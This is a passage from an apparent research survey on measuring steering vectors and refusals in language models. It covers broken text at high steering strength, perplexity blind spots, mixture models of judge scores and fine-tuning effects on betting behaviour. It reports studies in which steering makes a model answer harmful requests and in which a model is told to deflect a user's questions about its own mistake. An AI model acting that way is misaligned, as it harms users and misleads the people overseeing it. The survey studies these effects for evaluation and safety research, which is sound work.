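It would help to know in advance which vectors are unreliable. Braun and colleagues found that a vector had a larger effect, and had the reverse effect on fewer questions, when the individual differences a(x, y₊) − a(x, y₋) that are averaged to make it pointed in similar directions. It also worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answer overlapped little along the steering direction. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis that builds on this work, Braun (2025) attributes the failures to adding the same vector to every input when the model may represent the behavior in a way that no single direction can capture.

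Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the test to six newer models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = (length of v)² / (variance of the positive activations + variance of the negative activations)

Each variance is summed over all the dimensions of the activations. Across combinations of dataset, layer and model, the ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76, which accounts for a little over half of the variation in steerability. In artificial activations where the true direction of the behavior was known, the ratio tended to be higher when the vector lay closer to that direction (a rank correlation of 0.91). This suggests that steering fails when the examples don't isolate the behavior well.

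Bhattarai and Alhanai defined steerability as the slope of the average logit difference. Their ratio therefore predicts how far the average moves, and a large average effect can still include many reversals. The link to reversals comes from Braun and colleagues, who tested only one model.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no such relationship across 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B, where the correlation between the separation of the examples and steering success was −0.045. The two results may be compatible, because Bas and Novak measured separation by the size of the difference without dividing it by the spread, and they had a judge score free-form text, which can break down in ways that a choice between two logits can't. For now, a developer would do better to test a vector on held-out prompts and count the reversals directly.

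### Broken text at high strength

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives the clearest figures on how text breaks down under steering. Cao, Lou and colleagues gave the same prompts to Qwen3.5-27B and to a copy fine-tuned on insecure code, and used the average difference in activations as the steering vector. They tested whether this vector would make the original model harmful on unrelated requests, as fine-tuning on insecure code can. They added it at the first 16 of the model's 64 layers and had the model answer 313 harmful requests at each of five steering strengths.

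A judge gave each answer a coherence score from 0 to 100, and scores above 50 counted as coherent. A clear refusal can score high, so the measure separates refusals from broken text. The number of coherent harmful answers rose from 1 at strength 1 to 27 at strength 2 and 117 at strength 2.5. It then fell to 40 at strength 3 and zero at strength 5. The number of coherent answers of any kind shows why:

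| Strength | Coherent answers (of 313) | Mean coherence | Coherent and harmful | Harmful share of coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 | 94.05 | 1 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 63 | 26.43 | 40 | 63% |
| 5 | 4 | 4.30 | 0 | 0% |

The number of coherent harmful answers fell from 117 to zero between strengths 2.5 and 5. Cao and colleagues warn against taking this drop as a sign that the model had become safe again. Some of the answers were broken text. One at strength 3 began with the same formatting marker four times in a row, and one at strength 5 began with a line-break code and an end-of-text marker.

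Most of the failed answers were badly broken. At strength 3, the 63 coherent answers each scored above 50, so the other 250 must have averaged less than 21 for the overall mean to be 26.43.

The trimming method from the discussion of refusals shows how steering affected the answers that stayed coherent. Only 63 of the 313 answers, about a fifth, stayed coherent at strength 3, so their prompts might have been unusual. But only one of the 313 answers was harmful at strength 1, so any 63 prompts would have produced at most one harmful answer, or 1.6%. At strength 3, 63% of the coherent answers were harmful. Stronger steering therefore raised the harmful share for these prompts by about 62 or 63 percentage points, whichever prompts they were. The vector had a large real effect on the meaningful answers and turned most of the others into broken text.

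A count of zero harmful answers can come from a model that still works, as well as from one that has almost stopped producing language. Cao and colleagues built another vector from a copy of the model fine-tuned on secure code, and added it at strength 3 to layers 22 to 25. The model then gave 313 answers, all coherent and none harmful.

The exact rates are less certain than these contrasts. For the insecure-code vector at strength 3 in layers 22 to 25, the paper reports two different rates of coherent harmful answers, 23.3% in its main comparison and 33.6% in a comparison of layers, although the settings appear to be the same.

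Bas and Novak found a similar rise and fall in trait scores, which measure how strongly a reply shows the target behavior. They tested steering strengths from 1 to 20 with vectors for personality traits, personas, writing styles, public figures and misaligned behaviors such as deception. On average, the trait score peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined, while coherence fell steadily as strength increased.

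The hurdle model's formula for the mean can explain such a curve. If a share p of replies are broken and score 0 for the trait, the mean is (1 − p)m, where m is the average trait score of the other replies. As the strength increases, m might rise from 40 to 70 to 90 while p rises from 0 to 0.2 to 0.7. The mean would then go from 40 to 56 and down to 27, even though the trait keeps getting stronger in the unbroken replies. To choose a strength, a developer needs to see p and m separately.

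An average coherence score, like an average safety score, doesn't show how an effect is spread across replies. Coherence averaged 49.3 across all of Bas and Novak's steering trials, compared with about 88 when they told the model which role to play. The lower average could mean that about half of the replies were unreadable, or that all of them were somewhat confused.

### Inducing a trait and suppressing it

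The steering strength at which text breaks down depends on the direction. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) built vectors for six traits, including evil, sycophancy and humor, and applied them in both directions to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used 200 prompts per trait and repeated each run five times. For all six traits in both models, coherence fell earlier and more steeply when they amplified the trait than when they suppressed it.

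Izawa and colleagues attribute the difference to how unusual the target is. Suppressing evil moves the model toward the neutral replies it normally gives, while amplifying it moves the model toward text it rarely writes. This is encouraging for safety, because developers often want to suppress a harmful trait. But coherence still declined when they suppressed a trait too strongly.

The hallucination result is harder to interpret than the other five because the coherence score also penalised made-up facts. A vector meant to cause hallucinations would therefore lower the score if it worked. This overlap can't explain the same pattern for traits such as humor.

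### The perplexity blind spot

Many steering studies have checked for damage with standard tests that can miss broken text. Izawa and colleagues found that scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by no more than 0.5% for every trait except hallucination, even at strengths where free-form replies were incoherent. A model can therefore still choose the right answer when it can no longer write coherent text. Scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell modestly, but only at higher strengths than those at which coherence collapsed.

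Another common check is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens, with pᵢ the probability the model gives to token i after reading the tokens before it,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ)

If every token has a probability of 5%, the perplexity is 20. Random words have low probabilities and therefore high perplexity, so a developer might discard outputs whose perplexity is above some limit. But text that repeats one word is very easy to predict. If each repetition has a probability of 90%, the perplexity is about 1.1, far below that of good prose.

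Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, observed both kinds of failure. Jeong steered nine models, with up to 3 billion parameters, toward emotions such as calm, hostility and happiness, and compared the perplexity of their outputs at a weak strength and one ten times as high:

| Model | Weak steering | Strong steering | Jeong's description of the text |
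|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B, base | 14.9 | 1,869.8 | incoherent |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, instruction-tuned | 40.8 | 958.8 | incoherent |
| Gemma-3 1B, base | 39.8 | 25.1 | repetitive |
| Gemma-3 1B, instruction-tuned | 60.5 | 19.6 | repetitive |
| Gemma-2 2B, base | 29.8 | 5.0 | coherent |

A filter that rejects text with a perplexity above 100 would reject the Llama and Qwen outputs but accept both sets from Gemma-3, some of which repeated words such as "contentment". The perplexity of the Gemma-3 outputs even fell when they broke down. Adding a lower limit would not solve the problem, because Gemma-2's outputs had the lowest perplexity of all and Jeong classed them as coherent. Either they were more repetitive than that label suggests, or coherent text can be as predictable as repetitive text.

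Jeong ran only six scenarios per model and always chose the most probable token, which makes loops more likely. These figures therefore don't show how often repetition would occur in ordinary use, but they do show that low perplexity doesn't rule it out. Direct measures of repetition, such as the share of word sequences that an output repeats, are easy to add. A coherence judge can also catch other kinds of broken text.

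### Offers in economic games

Economic games offer a simpler test of whether steering shifts every output, because the outcome is an amount of money. *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) steered Qwen 2.5-7B with a vector made from altruistic and selfish replies to moral dilemmas. In the dictator game, where the model could give away any part of $100, it gave $15 on average without steering and $55 at strength 3.

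These averages could mean that typical gifts rose from about $15 to about $55. They could also come from a change in the mix of a few round amounts. If 70% of gifts are $0 and 30% are $50, the average is $15. If 90% are $50 and 10% are $100, it is $55. This second explanation is realistic, because nearly all of GPT-3.5's gifts were one of two amounts when it played a version of this game in Phelps and Russell's experiments. Sun and Zhang plotted only the average at each strength, so their plot can't distinguish the two explanations.

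Sun and Zhang observed that replies became less varied at high steering strengths, as we would expect if the answers cluster on a few amounts. In the prisoner's dilemma the model has only two choices, so steering can only change how often it cooperates. They note that the altruism ratings in that game rose mainly because the model cooperated more often, not because its replies gradually became more generous.

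Steering away from altruism had a weaker effect. The model became slightly more selfish as the strength fell to −2, but below that its average offers in the dictator game and one other game rose again. A straight-line fit over the whole range would have hidden this reversal. In a game about making amends for a past loss, steering also changed the model's words more than its actions. The altruism rating tripled between strengths 0 and 5, while the amount offered rose by only half.

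In a second study, *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B with a vector made from selected features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. The model then played a trust game, in which the other player receives three times what the model sends and may return some of it. On average, the model sent 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% with generous steering and 2.8% with selfish steering.

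Zhang and colleagues plotted distributions as well as averages, but they smoothed the distributions by replacing each amount with a small bell curve and adding the curves together. This would turn two spikes at $0 and $50 into two broad humps, and could merge several nearby spikes into one hump. The underlying distribution for each prompt must consist of spikes, because the researchers used only the valid amounts among the ten most probable next tokens. They describe positive steering as moving gifts toward an equal split and negative steering as moving them toward zero. This suggests that probability moved between a few favored amounts, but the raw probabilities would be needed to confirm it.

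Their method also can't detect broken text. The researchers removed tokens that weren't valid amounts and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, so the plotted distribution could have stayed the same even if steering had cut the chance of a valid answer from 95% to 30%. However, the same vector had a negligible effect on three arithmetic puzzles that also required a whole number as the answer, which suggests that it didn't disrupt the model's numerical answers in general.

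### Shifts that keep the text coherent

At moderate strengths, steering can change a model's behavior while leaving the text largely coherent. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They told Llama-3.3-70B that it had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and instructed it to deflect when the affected user asked about it. They then steered the model toward honesty in 112 such scenarios. With three methods, honesty scores rose to between 62 and 77 out of 100 at the best layers, while coherence stayed between 87 and 89. Steering toward compassion gave similar results when the model had been instructed to be dismissive.

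These coherence scores limit how much of the text can have been broken. Even if every other reply had scored 100, at most 13% of replies could have scored 0. But the scores come from the best layers, so a developer who chose a layer without testing would probably get worse results. An average honesty score of 70 doesn't show whether every reply became more honest or most became fully honest while the rest kept deflecting. The researchers had a separate score for each scenario, so comparing each scenario's scores with and without steering could answer this.

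The honesty vector also worked outside the scenarios used to build it. It raised scores on MASK, an honesty benchmark. It also doubled the rate at which investigators in AuditBench, another test, uncovered behaviors that fine-tuning had hidden in a model. A vector that had only damaged the model's language would be unlikely to do either.

Two of the three methods try to avoid damage by steering only where it seems necessary. They measure how far each token's activations lie along the steering direction, a number called the projection ρ. A classifier trained on honest and dishonest replies sets a threshold t. If ρ is above t, the method leaves the token alone. If ρ is below t, one method moves the projection to a fixed target s on the honest side:

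a′ = a + (s − ρ)u

Here u is the steering direction, scaled to length 1. The other method reflects the activations across the threshold by adding 2α(t − ρ)u, where α is the strength. With α = 1, a token's activation ends up as far above the threshold as it was below, so one that starts just below hardly moves.

In conversations of five or ten turns, uniform steering made the model repeat itself a lot, both within a reply and from one turn to the next. The selective methods had a similar effect on the trait but caused much less repetition. They also generally preserved scores on ability tests better.

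Most steering acts on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer of the model adds its output. Izawa and colleagues instead steered attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. They traced the six traits to three heads in a single layer. Steering only these heads could produce the traits with much less loss of coherence than steering the whole residual stream.

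### Why strong steering breaks text

Sun and Zhang mention a possible explanation, which they credit to Eric Bigelow and colleagues. During training, each layer receives only the activations that earlier layers produce from real text, and these fill a small part of the space of possible activations. A steering vector moves activations in a straight line, ten times as far at strength 10 as at strength 1. At low strengths, the new activations still resemble those of some ordinary text, perhaps text with a more honest or more hostile tone. At high strengths, they may resemble nothing from training, and the later layers have not learned to respond to them sensibly. The damage can then build up, because each broken token becomes part of the input for the next.

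This would explain why steering in either direction reduces coherence, and why coherence can fall suddenly, as it did between strengths 1 and 3 in Cao and colleagues' experiment. It also fits the asymmetry between inducing and suppressing a trait, since a vector that points toward unusual text should move activations out of the familiar region sooner.

Izawa and colleagues put more weight on impurities in the vector. The residual stream carries information about many things, so the average difference between two sets of examples also contains components unrelated to the trait, and strong steering amplifies them. Their success with three heads supports this explanation. So does Bas and Novak's finding that vegan persona vectors built from more examples, which should contain less noise, worked at higher strengths before the text collapsed. The two explanations are compatible, because the unrelated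 components could push the activations out of the familiar region.

In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) built a limit of this kind into the vector's design. The method starts from how often each sparse autoencoder feature is active in ordinary text, then selects features that move the model toward the target without changing these frequencies too much. Morise used it to make Llama 3.1 8B ask seven kinds of question, such as questions about causes or alternatives. For four of the seven, a judge placed more than 90% of the outputs in the intended category at the best strength, but fluency still fell at high strengths. The method did better than an earlier one for six of the seven kinds, but the two also choose features differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much the limit itself contributed.

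Jeong found that in Gemma-3 1B, the activations for unrelated neutral sentences pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.988, where 1 means identical directions. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2 3B, the figure was 0.686. This might mean that Gemma-3 has a narrower familiar region, which could make its text break down more severely. Both models failed under strong steering, but Gemma-3 repeated itself while Llama produced incoherent text. A narrow region might help explain why a model fails, but not, by itself, which kind of broken text it produces.

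## Inferring response types that nobody labelled

A developer may have scores but no labels showing which outputs are refusals or broken text. Published data sometimes leave out the outputs themselves, and outputs can also differ in a way that nobody thought to ask the judge about. A mixture model tries to recover the missing labels from the shape of the score distribution. With two response types, it describes the scores as

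f(y) = w g(y) + (1 − w) h(y)

Here g is the curve for the scores of one type, h is the curve for the other, and w is the share of outputs of the first type. The two curves in a mixture can overlap, so the developer can only calculate how likely an output is to be of each type, whereas in a hurdle model the developer already knows each output's type.

Suppose refusals make up 20% of outputs and score around 92, with a standard deviation of 4. Ordinary outputs score around 70, with a standard deviation of 12, and both types follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve. At a score of 88, the refusal curve has a height of 0.0605 and the ordinary curve a height of 0.0108. Multiplying each height by its type's share gives 0.2 × 0.0605 = 0.0121 for refusals and 0.8 × 0.0108 = 0.0086 for ordinary outputs. The probability that the output is a refusal is therefore 0.0121/(0.0121 + 0.0086), or about 58%. Other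 scores give these results:

| Score | Probability of a refusal |
|---|---|
| 80 | 1% |
| 88 | 58% |
| 92 | 80% |
| 95 | 83% |
| 100 | 70% |

The probability of a refusal falls again near a score of 100 because the ordinary curve is wider and drops more slowly. It never exceeds 83% at any score.

The overall share of refusals is easier to estimate than the type of any one output. If the curves are right, adding up the probabilities over 1,000 outputs gives about 200 refusals. But if the developer labelled every output scoring above about 87 as a refusal, they would correctly label about 177 of the 200 refusals and mislabel about 61 ordinary answers.

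### The two steps of expectation-maximization

In practice the developer doesn't know the share, the averages or the spreads. The expectation-maximization algorithm, which Arthur Dempster, Nan Laird and Donald Rubin named in 1977, estimates them by starting from a guess and repeating two steps.

The expectation step is the calculation above. For each output i, it gives the probability of a refusal under the current guess:

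rᵢ = w g(yᵢ) / [w g(yᵢ) + (1 − w) h(yᵢ)]

The maximization step uses these probabilities to split each output between the two types, so an output with r = 0.58 counts as 0.58 of a refusal and 0.42 of an ordinary answer. The new share w is the average of all the rᵢ, and the new refusal average is Σrᵢyᵢ/Σrᵢ. The ordinary average uses 1 − rᵢ as the weights, and each type's spread uses the same weights as its average.

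For five outputs that score 60, 72, 80, 88 and 94, the starting values in the example give refusal probabilities of about 0, 0, 0.01, 0.58 and 0.83. These add up to about 1.43, so the new estimated share of refusals is 1.43/5, or about 29%. The average score moves from 92 to 91.4 for refusals and from 70 to 73.8 for ordinary outputs. The next round starts from these numbers.

Each round keeps or raises the likelihood of the data under the fit, so the estimates normally settle. They can settle on a split that is better only than similar splits, so developers start from several guesses and keep the best result. The fit can also fail when there is a spike of identical scores. If one normal curve centers on the spike and keeps narrowing, its height there grows without limit, and so does the likelihood. This would happen in case B, where 200 outputs score exactly 100. The developer should count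 such a spike separately instead of fitting a curve to it.

### Testing whether only the share changed

To study an intervention, the developer fits the before and after scores together. In the simpler fit, g and h stay the same and only w changes, as in case B. In the fuller fit, the ordinary curve can also move.

Suppose 5% of baseline outputs are refusals and scores follow the two curves from the example, which gives a mean of 71.1. An intervention then raises the mean to 74.4. This could happen because the share of refusals rose to 20%, or because the average score of ordinary answers rose from 70 to about 73.5. Both changes produce the same mean but different histograms. At baseline, about 106 of every 1,000 outputs score above 88. That number would rise to 222 if refusals became more common, and to 149 if ordinary answers scored higher.

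The fuller fit always matches the data at least as well as the simpler one, in which only w changes, because it has more numbers to adjust. To check whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce, the developer can generate several hundred artificial datasets from the simpler fit and fit both versions to each. This shows how much the fuller fit gains when the ordinary curve hasn't moved. If the real gain exceeds 95% of the simulated ones, the simpler fit is probably wrong.

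Another way is to fit both versions to the scores from half of the prompts and calculate how likely each version makes the scores from the other half. Extra flexibility that only matches noise will lower this held-out likelihood. All the outputs from one prompt have to go into the same half, since otherwise the versions would be tested on outputs very similar to those they were fitted to.

Simulation is also safer for testing whether there are two types at all. Standard significance tables don't apply to that test, because when w is 0 the shape of the curve g doesn't affect the fit.

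A clear movement of the ordinary curve doesn't prove that the model's answers improved. In case C, the ordinary scores rise only because refusals replaced the lowest-scoring ordinary answers.

### Splits that fit but aren't real

Everything so far depends on the assumed shapes of g and h. Without those assumptions, the scores can't determine the split, which statisticians call non-identifiability. In the three cases, the baseline scores spread evenly from 30 to 80. They could be an equal mixture of one type that scores 30 to 55 and another that scores 55 to 80. They could also be 20% from 30 to 40 and 80% from 40 to 80, or two types in any proportion that both range from 30 to 80. More outputs wouldn't help, because all of these mixtures produce the same histogram.

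Assuming normal curves does pick out one split, but that split may reflect the assumption more than the outputs. If a single population of scores is skewed, one curve can cover the bulk and a second can cover the long tail. The flat baseline isn't skewed, but it isn't normal either. A common way to choose the number of curves is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Using an approximation to the best two-curve fit, I calculate that for 1,000 baseline outputs, two normal curves score better than one by more than 100 BIC points, where a difference of 10 usually counts as very strong evidence.

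 Yet the baseline has only one response type.

Medical researchers have disagreed about a mixture of this kind. In an earlier analysis of 232 antidepressant trials, researchers sorted patients' responses into three types and inferred that 15% of participants had a large improvement specific to the drug. Meyerson, Pieper and Hoyle (2023), in *Use of Quantile Treatment Effects Analysis to Describe Antidepressant Response*, suspected that the types were a statistical artifact. They took the 57,313 participants with severe depression, ranked the drug and placebo groups separately by improvement, and compared the two groups at the same ranks. Improvement was greater on the drug at every rank they examined, by about 3 percentage points at the top and almost 14 near the middle.

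This pattern is compatible with nearly every patient gaining a little, but only if patients would have ranked about the same with or without the drug. Nearly the same trial data can therefore support either "a few patients gained a lot" or "most patients gained a little", depending on an assumption that researchers can't fully test from the scores. Meyerson and colleagues accept that the truth may lie between these two accounts.

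If the same two response types appear in the untreated group, the treatment didn't create them, so it is useful to fit that group separately. *Toward precision psychiatry* did this for a trial of the drug nelivaptan, fitting two normal curves to the 62 treated patients and another two to the 63 on placebo. A developer should likewise fit the baseline model's outputs before attributing two types to an intervention.

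### What a test for two peaks can show

Counting the peaks in a histogram doesn't require assuming normal curves, but two types don't always make two peaks. Two normal curves of equal size and spread merge into one peak unless their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. Men and women differ in average height by less than that, so a histogram of adult heights has a single peak.

*The Dip Test of Unimodality* (Hartigan and Hartigan, 1985) introduced the standard test for whether a distribution has more than one peak. The dip is the largest gap between the sample's cumulative curve (the share of outputs at or below each score) and the closest cumulative curve of any one-peaked distribution. To get a p-value, the researcher compares this dip with the dips of random samples from a flat distribution, the hardest one-peaked case to distinguish from two peaks. The test would therefore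 usually classify the flat baseline on which BIC failed as one-peaked.

A non-significant result doesn't show that there is only one type. In a simulation with 31,000 points, *Analyzing the fine structure of distributions* found that two equal normal curves had to be about 2.4 standard deviations apart before the test usually detected them. Small samples need a wider gap. Maechler's software documentation, *Hartigan's Dip Test Statistic for Unimodality*, gives an example of two groups of 50 points, three standard deviations apart, and notes that the result is usually not significant.

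A significant result is evidence of at least two peaks, but it doesn't show what causes them. The peaks could be refusals and answers, or two topics on which the model always answers but scores differently. Ratings from 1 to 5 are a further problem because each rating forms its own spike, so a large sample will nearly always give a significant dip. The test would detect the gap between the answers and the refusals at 100 equally well in cases B and C, but it wouldn't show which answers the refusals replaced.

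Some researchers instead use the bimodality coefficient, which combines a distribution's skewness with the weight of its tails. Values above 0.555 are supposed to indicate two peaks, but a very skewed distribution with one peak can exceed that too. *Good things peak in pairs* recommends using both measures and looking at the histogram when they disagree.

### Refusing half the prompts, or every prompt half the time

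Suppose a histogram pooled across prompts has two equal peaks, and the developer has confirmed that the upper one consists of refusals. The histogram would be the same whether the model always refuses half of the prompts and always answers the rest, or refuses every prompt half the time.

As in case B, repeated samples of each prompt separate these possibilities. With ten samples per prompt, the first model gives ten refusals or none. The second would do so for only about one prompt in 500. If θ is the chance that the model refuses a given prompt, the variation in refusals divides into two parts:

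total variance = variance of θ between prompts + average of θ(1 − θ) within prompts

The total is 0.25 for both models. All of it lies between prompts for the first model and within prompts for the second.

Vandermeulen and Scott (2015) proved in *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* that if there are m types of prompt, 2m − 1 samples of each prompt are enough to identify the types without assuming anything about the shape of their score distributions. With one sample fewer per prompt, some mixtures remain ambiguous. If there are two types, the developer therefore needs three samples of each prompt.

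Two samples per prompt can fail to distinguish models with different refusal patterns. For example, one model might refuse half of the prompts 20% of the time and the other half 80% of the time, while another refuses 36% of the prompts 10% of the time and the remaining 64% of them 72.5% of the time. With two samples per prompt, both models give two refusals for 34% of prompts, one refusal for 32% and none for 34%. With three samples, the first model gives exactly two refusals for 24.0% of prompts and the second for 28.7%, but a developer would still need several hundred prompts to detect that difference reliably.

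*Consistent Estimation of Identifiable Nonparametric Mixture Models from Grouped Observations* (2020) gives stronger conditions under which two samples per prompt are enough. These conditions hold, for example, if each type of prompt sometimes produces scores that the other type never does. All these results assume unlimited prompts, so a real evaluation should use more samples per prompt than the minimum.

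Real models fall between the two extremes. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts. He sampled each prompt 20 times across four temperatures, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. A judge labelled each output as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts produced outputs with different labels.

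At the highest temperature, Llama 3.1 8B's five samples received the same label for 76% of prompts. The model refused about 79% of the time over all temperatures, and if that had been the chance of refusal for every prompt, only about 31% of prompts would have had five matching labels. If each prompt had always produced the same outcome, the figure would have been 100%. By this rough comparison, most of the variation seems to lie between prompts. Errors by the judge may have made the model look less consistent than it was.

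The share of inconsistent prompts varied by topic. Larsen found that the most common label covered fewer than 16 of the 20 samples for 89% of copyright-related requests, but for none of the 15 prompts about self-harm. Separate histograms for each topic would show this difference, which a single pooled mixture would hide.

*RefusalBench* (2026) attributes only 2.2% of the variation in refusals of biology prompts to the prompt, but that figure pools many models, so it doesn't necessarily contradict this. If half of the models refused everything and half refused nothing, the prompt would explain none of the variation even though every model was perfectly consistent. The developer needs to calculate the prompt's share for each model separately.

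When a single prompt produces both refusals and answers, the outcome can become fixed very early in the model's reasoning. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* examined prompts with highly variable outcomes by restarting the model ten times from different points in its written reasoning. In many cases the variation almost disappeared after the first sentence, although in GPT-OSS-20B it declined more gradually. This is better evidence for two distinct response types than a histogram, because it shows individual responses becoming fixed as one type or the other.

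A developer could use both the refusals and the scores by adapting the two-level mixture model of Franzolini and colleagues. Their model groups people by which survey questions they answered with zero, then divides each group by the size of the other answers. For a language model, the first level would group prompts by how often the model refuses them, and the second would divide each group by the scores of the remaining answers.

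### Published mixtures of language-model scores

The closest published analyses concern ability, not safety. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) gave each test question its own probability of a correct answer. They used a mixture of one to four Beta curves, which are flexible curves between 0 and 1, to describe how these probabilities vary across questions. From this mixture, they predicted how often a model would answer the same question correctly 60 times in a row. With ten attempts per question, their predictions were off by 4.9 percentage points on average, compared with 12.0 for a calculation from the raw success rates.

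The same problem arises with refusals. A model that refuses a prompt 90% of the time has a 59% chance of refusing it all five times in five attempts. A developer who relied on that raw rate of 100% would predict that the model always refuses, but its chance of refusing 60 times in a row is only 0.2%. The mixture corrects for this by using the results on all the other prompts. Tironi and colleagues recommend the mixture only for predicting results over more attempts than the developer has made. They tested it on mathematics and science questions.

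Their results also show why the number of curves isn't the number of response types. On the largest benchmark, with five attempts per question, selecting by BIC always gave a single Beta curve. But one Beta curve can have peaks at both 0 and 1. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found this shape for all 16 models it tested on 99 coding problems, so each model tended to solve a given problem either almost every time or almost never.

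Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, came closer to the question of how an average changes, though they studied differences between training runs instead of outputs. In one experiment, they reset the last layer of a small Qwen model in 80 random ways and trained each version on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the data, most versions scored near zero. At 10%, the scores formed two clusters, one near zero and one at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all versions scored around or above 25%.

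The models in the lower cluster had not learned the answer format. An average accuracy for the 10% mixture would have described neither cluster well. The clusters also appeared in a continuous measure of error (dip test, p < 0.001), so they did not come only from marking answers right or wrong.

In a second experiment, on adding long numbers, Zhao and colleagues measured the share of successful runs separately from the average score of those runs. They counted a run as successful if its accuracy was above 20%, using a fixed cut-off rather than fitting a mixture. Both quantities rose gradually as the models grew, while the most common score jumped suddenly. In a third task, fewer runs succeeded over some ranges of model size, so average accuracy fell even though the successful runs kept improving.

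### Reading the outputs

If the developer has the outputs, labelling them is usually better than inferring their types from scores. Refusals are especially easy to label because they closely resemble one another. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) compared the responses of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B to harmful and ordinary instructions, and found that the responses to harmful ones shared far more of their wording. In the opening example, the developer could never be more than 83% sure from a score that a response was a refusal, but could often tell from its first line. With reliable labels, the developer can use a hurdle model instead of a mixture.

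A mixture model is more useful when nobody knows what to label. It might divide the ordinary answers into two groups, but the idea that these are two types of response remains a hypothesis until the developer reads some answers from each group and checks whether they differ in more than their scores.

The developer can also check the fit by reading 100 outputs with the same score, without seeing the fitted probabilities, and counting the refusals. In the opening example, about 58 of every 100 outputs that score 88 should be refusals. If there are only five, the two curves may still match the histogram, but the upper one doesn't represent refusals.

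## Fine-tuning that narrows, spoils or hides behaviour

Fine-tuning on safety data can change a model's answers to questions unrelated to safety. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) asked language models how much money they would risk on a bet, fine-tuned some of them on examples of harmless, helpful and honest replies, and asked again. They conclude that the tuning makes models more risk-averse. The averages mostly fit this, but the spread around them suggests that some of the tuned models were just repeating one answer.

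### A hundred answers of five dollars

The clearest example comes from a 2024 version of the study. A model based on Mistral had $10 and could bet any part of it, with equal chances of doubling or losing the stake. The researchers asked it 100 times how much it would bet. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on about 60 examples of harmless, helpful or honest replies, and another copy on all three sets, and asked each the same question. They also repeated the test with larger sums.

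| Fine-tuning | Mean stake out of $10 | Standard deviation | Mean stake out of $100 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.98 | 3.40 | 53.63 | 33.46 |
| Harmless | 5.00 | 0.00 | 49.60 | 4.00 |
| Helpful | 4.98 | 1.68 | 51.00 | 7.04 |
| Honest | 4.62 | 1.16 | 48.82 | 10.83 |
| All three | 1.82 | 2.49 | 30.57 | 25.23 |

To test for an effect, the researchers regressed the stake on a variable that is 1 for a tuned model and 0 for the original. With no other variables, the coefficient is the difference between the two means. For harmlessness tuning it is 5.00 − 6.98 = −1.98, with a t-statistic of −5.82, so the change is far larger than expected from chance. A smaller average stake counts as more risk aversion, so by this measure every row of the $10 results shows a more cautious model.

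That reading doesn't fit the harmlessness row well. If all of the original model's stakes had been between $5 and $10, with a mean of $6.98, their standard deviation could have been at most 2.45. It was 3.40, so some stakes must have been below $5. Tuning therefore raised the lowest stakes as well as lowering the highest, and the regression shows only the net effect.

With $100, the mean fell by only $4.03, which was no longer statistically significant (t = −1.20), and the drop with $500 was not significant either. The most consistent effect of harmlessness tuning was to make the answers vary much less, with the standard deviation falling by more than 85% at all three sums. The $100 figures exactly match 99 stakes of $50 and one of $10, so the tuned model seems to have nearly always staked half of what it had.

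Half is not an especially cautious stake here either. The bet is fair, so someone indifferent to risk has no reason to prefer one amount to another. When the researchers asked this model 180 times about its attitude to risk, varying the order of the options, it chose "risk-neutral" every time.

The combined model is a better candidate for real caution, since it called itself risk-averse in 175 of 180 replies. But very different sets of bets could produce its mean of $1.82 and standard deviation of 2.49. If it bet nothing in 64% of replies, $5 in 35% and the full $10 in 1%, the mean would be about 1.8 and the standard deviation about 2.5. The figures would be almost the same if it never declined the bet, but staked $1 in 90% of replies and $9.40 in the other 10%.

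A developer could settle this with the 100 raw answers by counting the zeros, looking at the nonzero stakes separately, and checking whether those stakes cluster on round numbers.

The raw answers would also show the refusals, which the summary figures leave out. When a model refused to name an amount, the researchers filled the gap with that model's average, which leaves the mean unchanged but makes the standard deviation smaller. To four decimals, the original model's mean was 6.9787, or 656/94, and its mean with $100 was 53.6277, or 5,041/94. If it named whole dollars, it probably gave 94 usable answers out of 100 each time. Six missing answers hardly matter, but the same method would turn one answer of $5 and 99 refusals into a mean of 5.00 and a standard deviation of zero. That probably didn't happen with the harmlessness-tuned model, which never refused the direct question about its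 attitude to risk.

### The same experiment with a better bet

The 2025 version covers 50 models and more tasks, and uses a different Mistral model for the main fine-tuning experiment. The model now has a 33% chance of winning two and a half times its stake, and otherwise loses the stake. The expected gain is 0.33 × 2.5 − 0.67 = 0.155, or about 15 cents per dollar, so someone indifferent to risk would stake the full $10. A low stake is better evidence of caution than in the first version, provided the model is responding to the terms of the bet.

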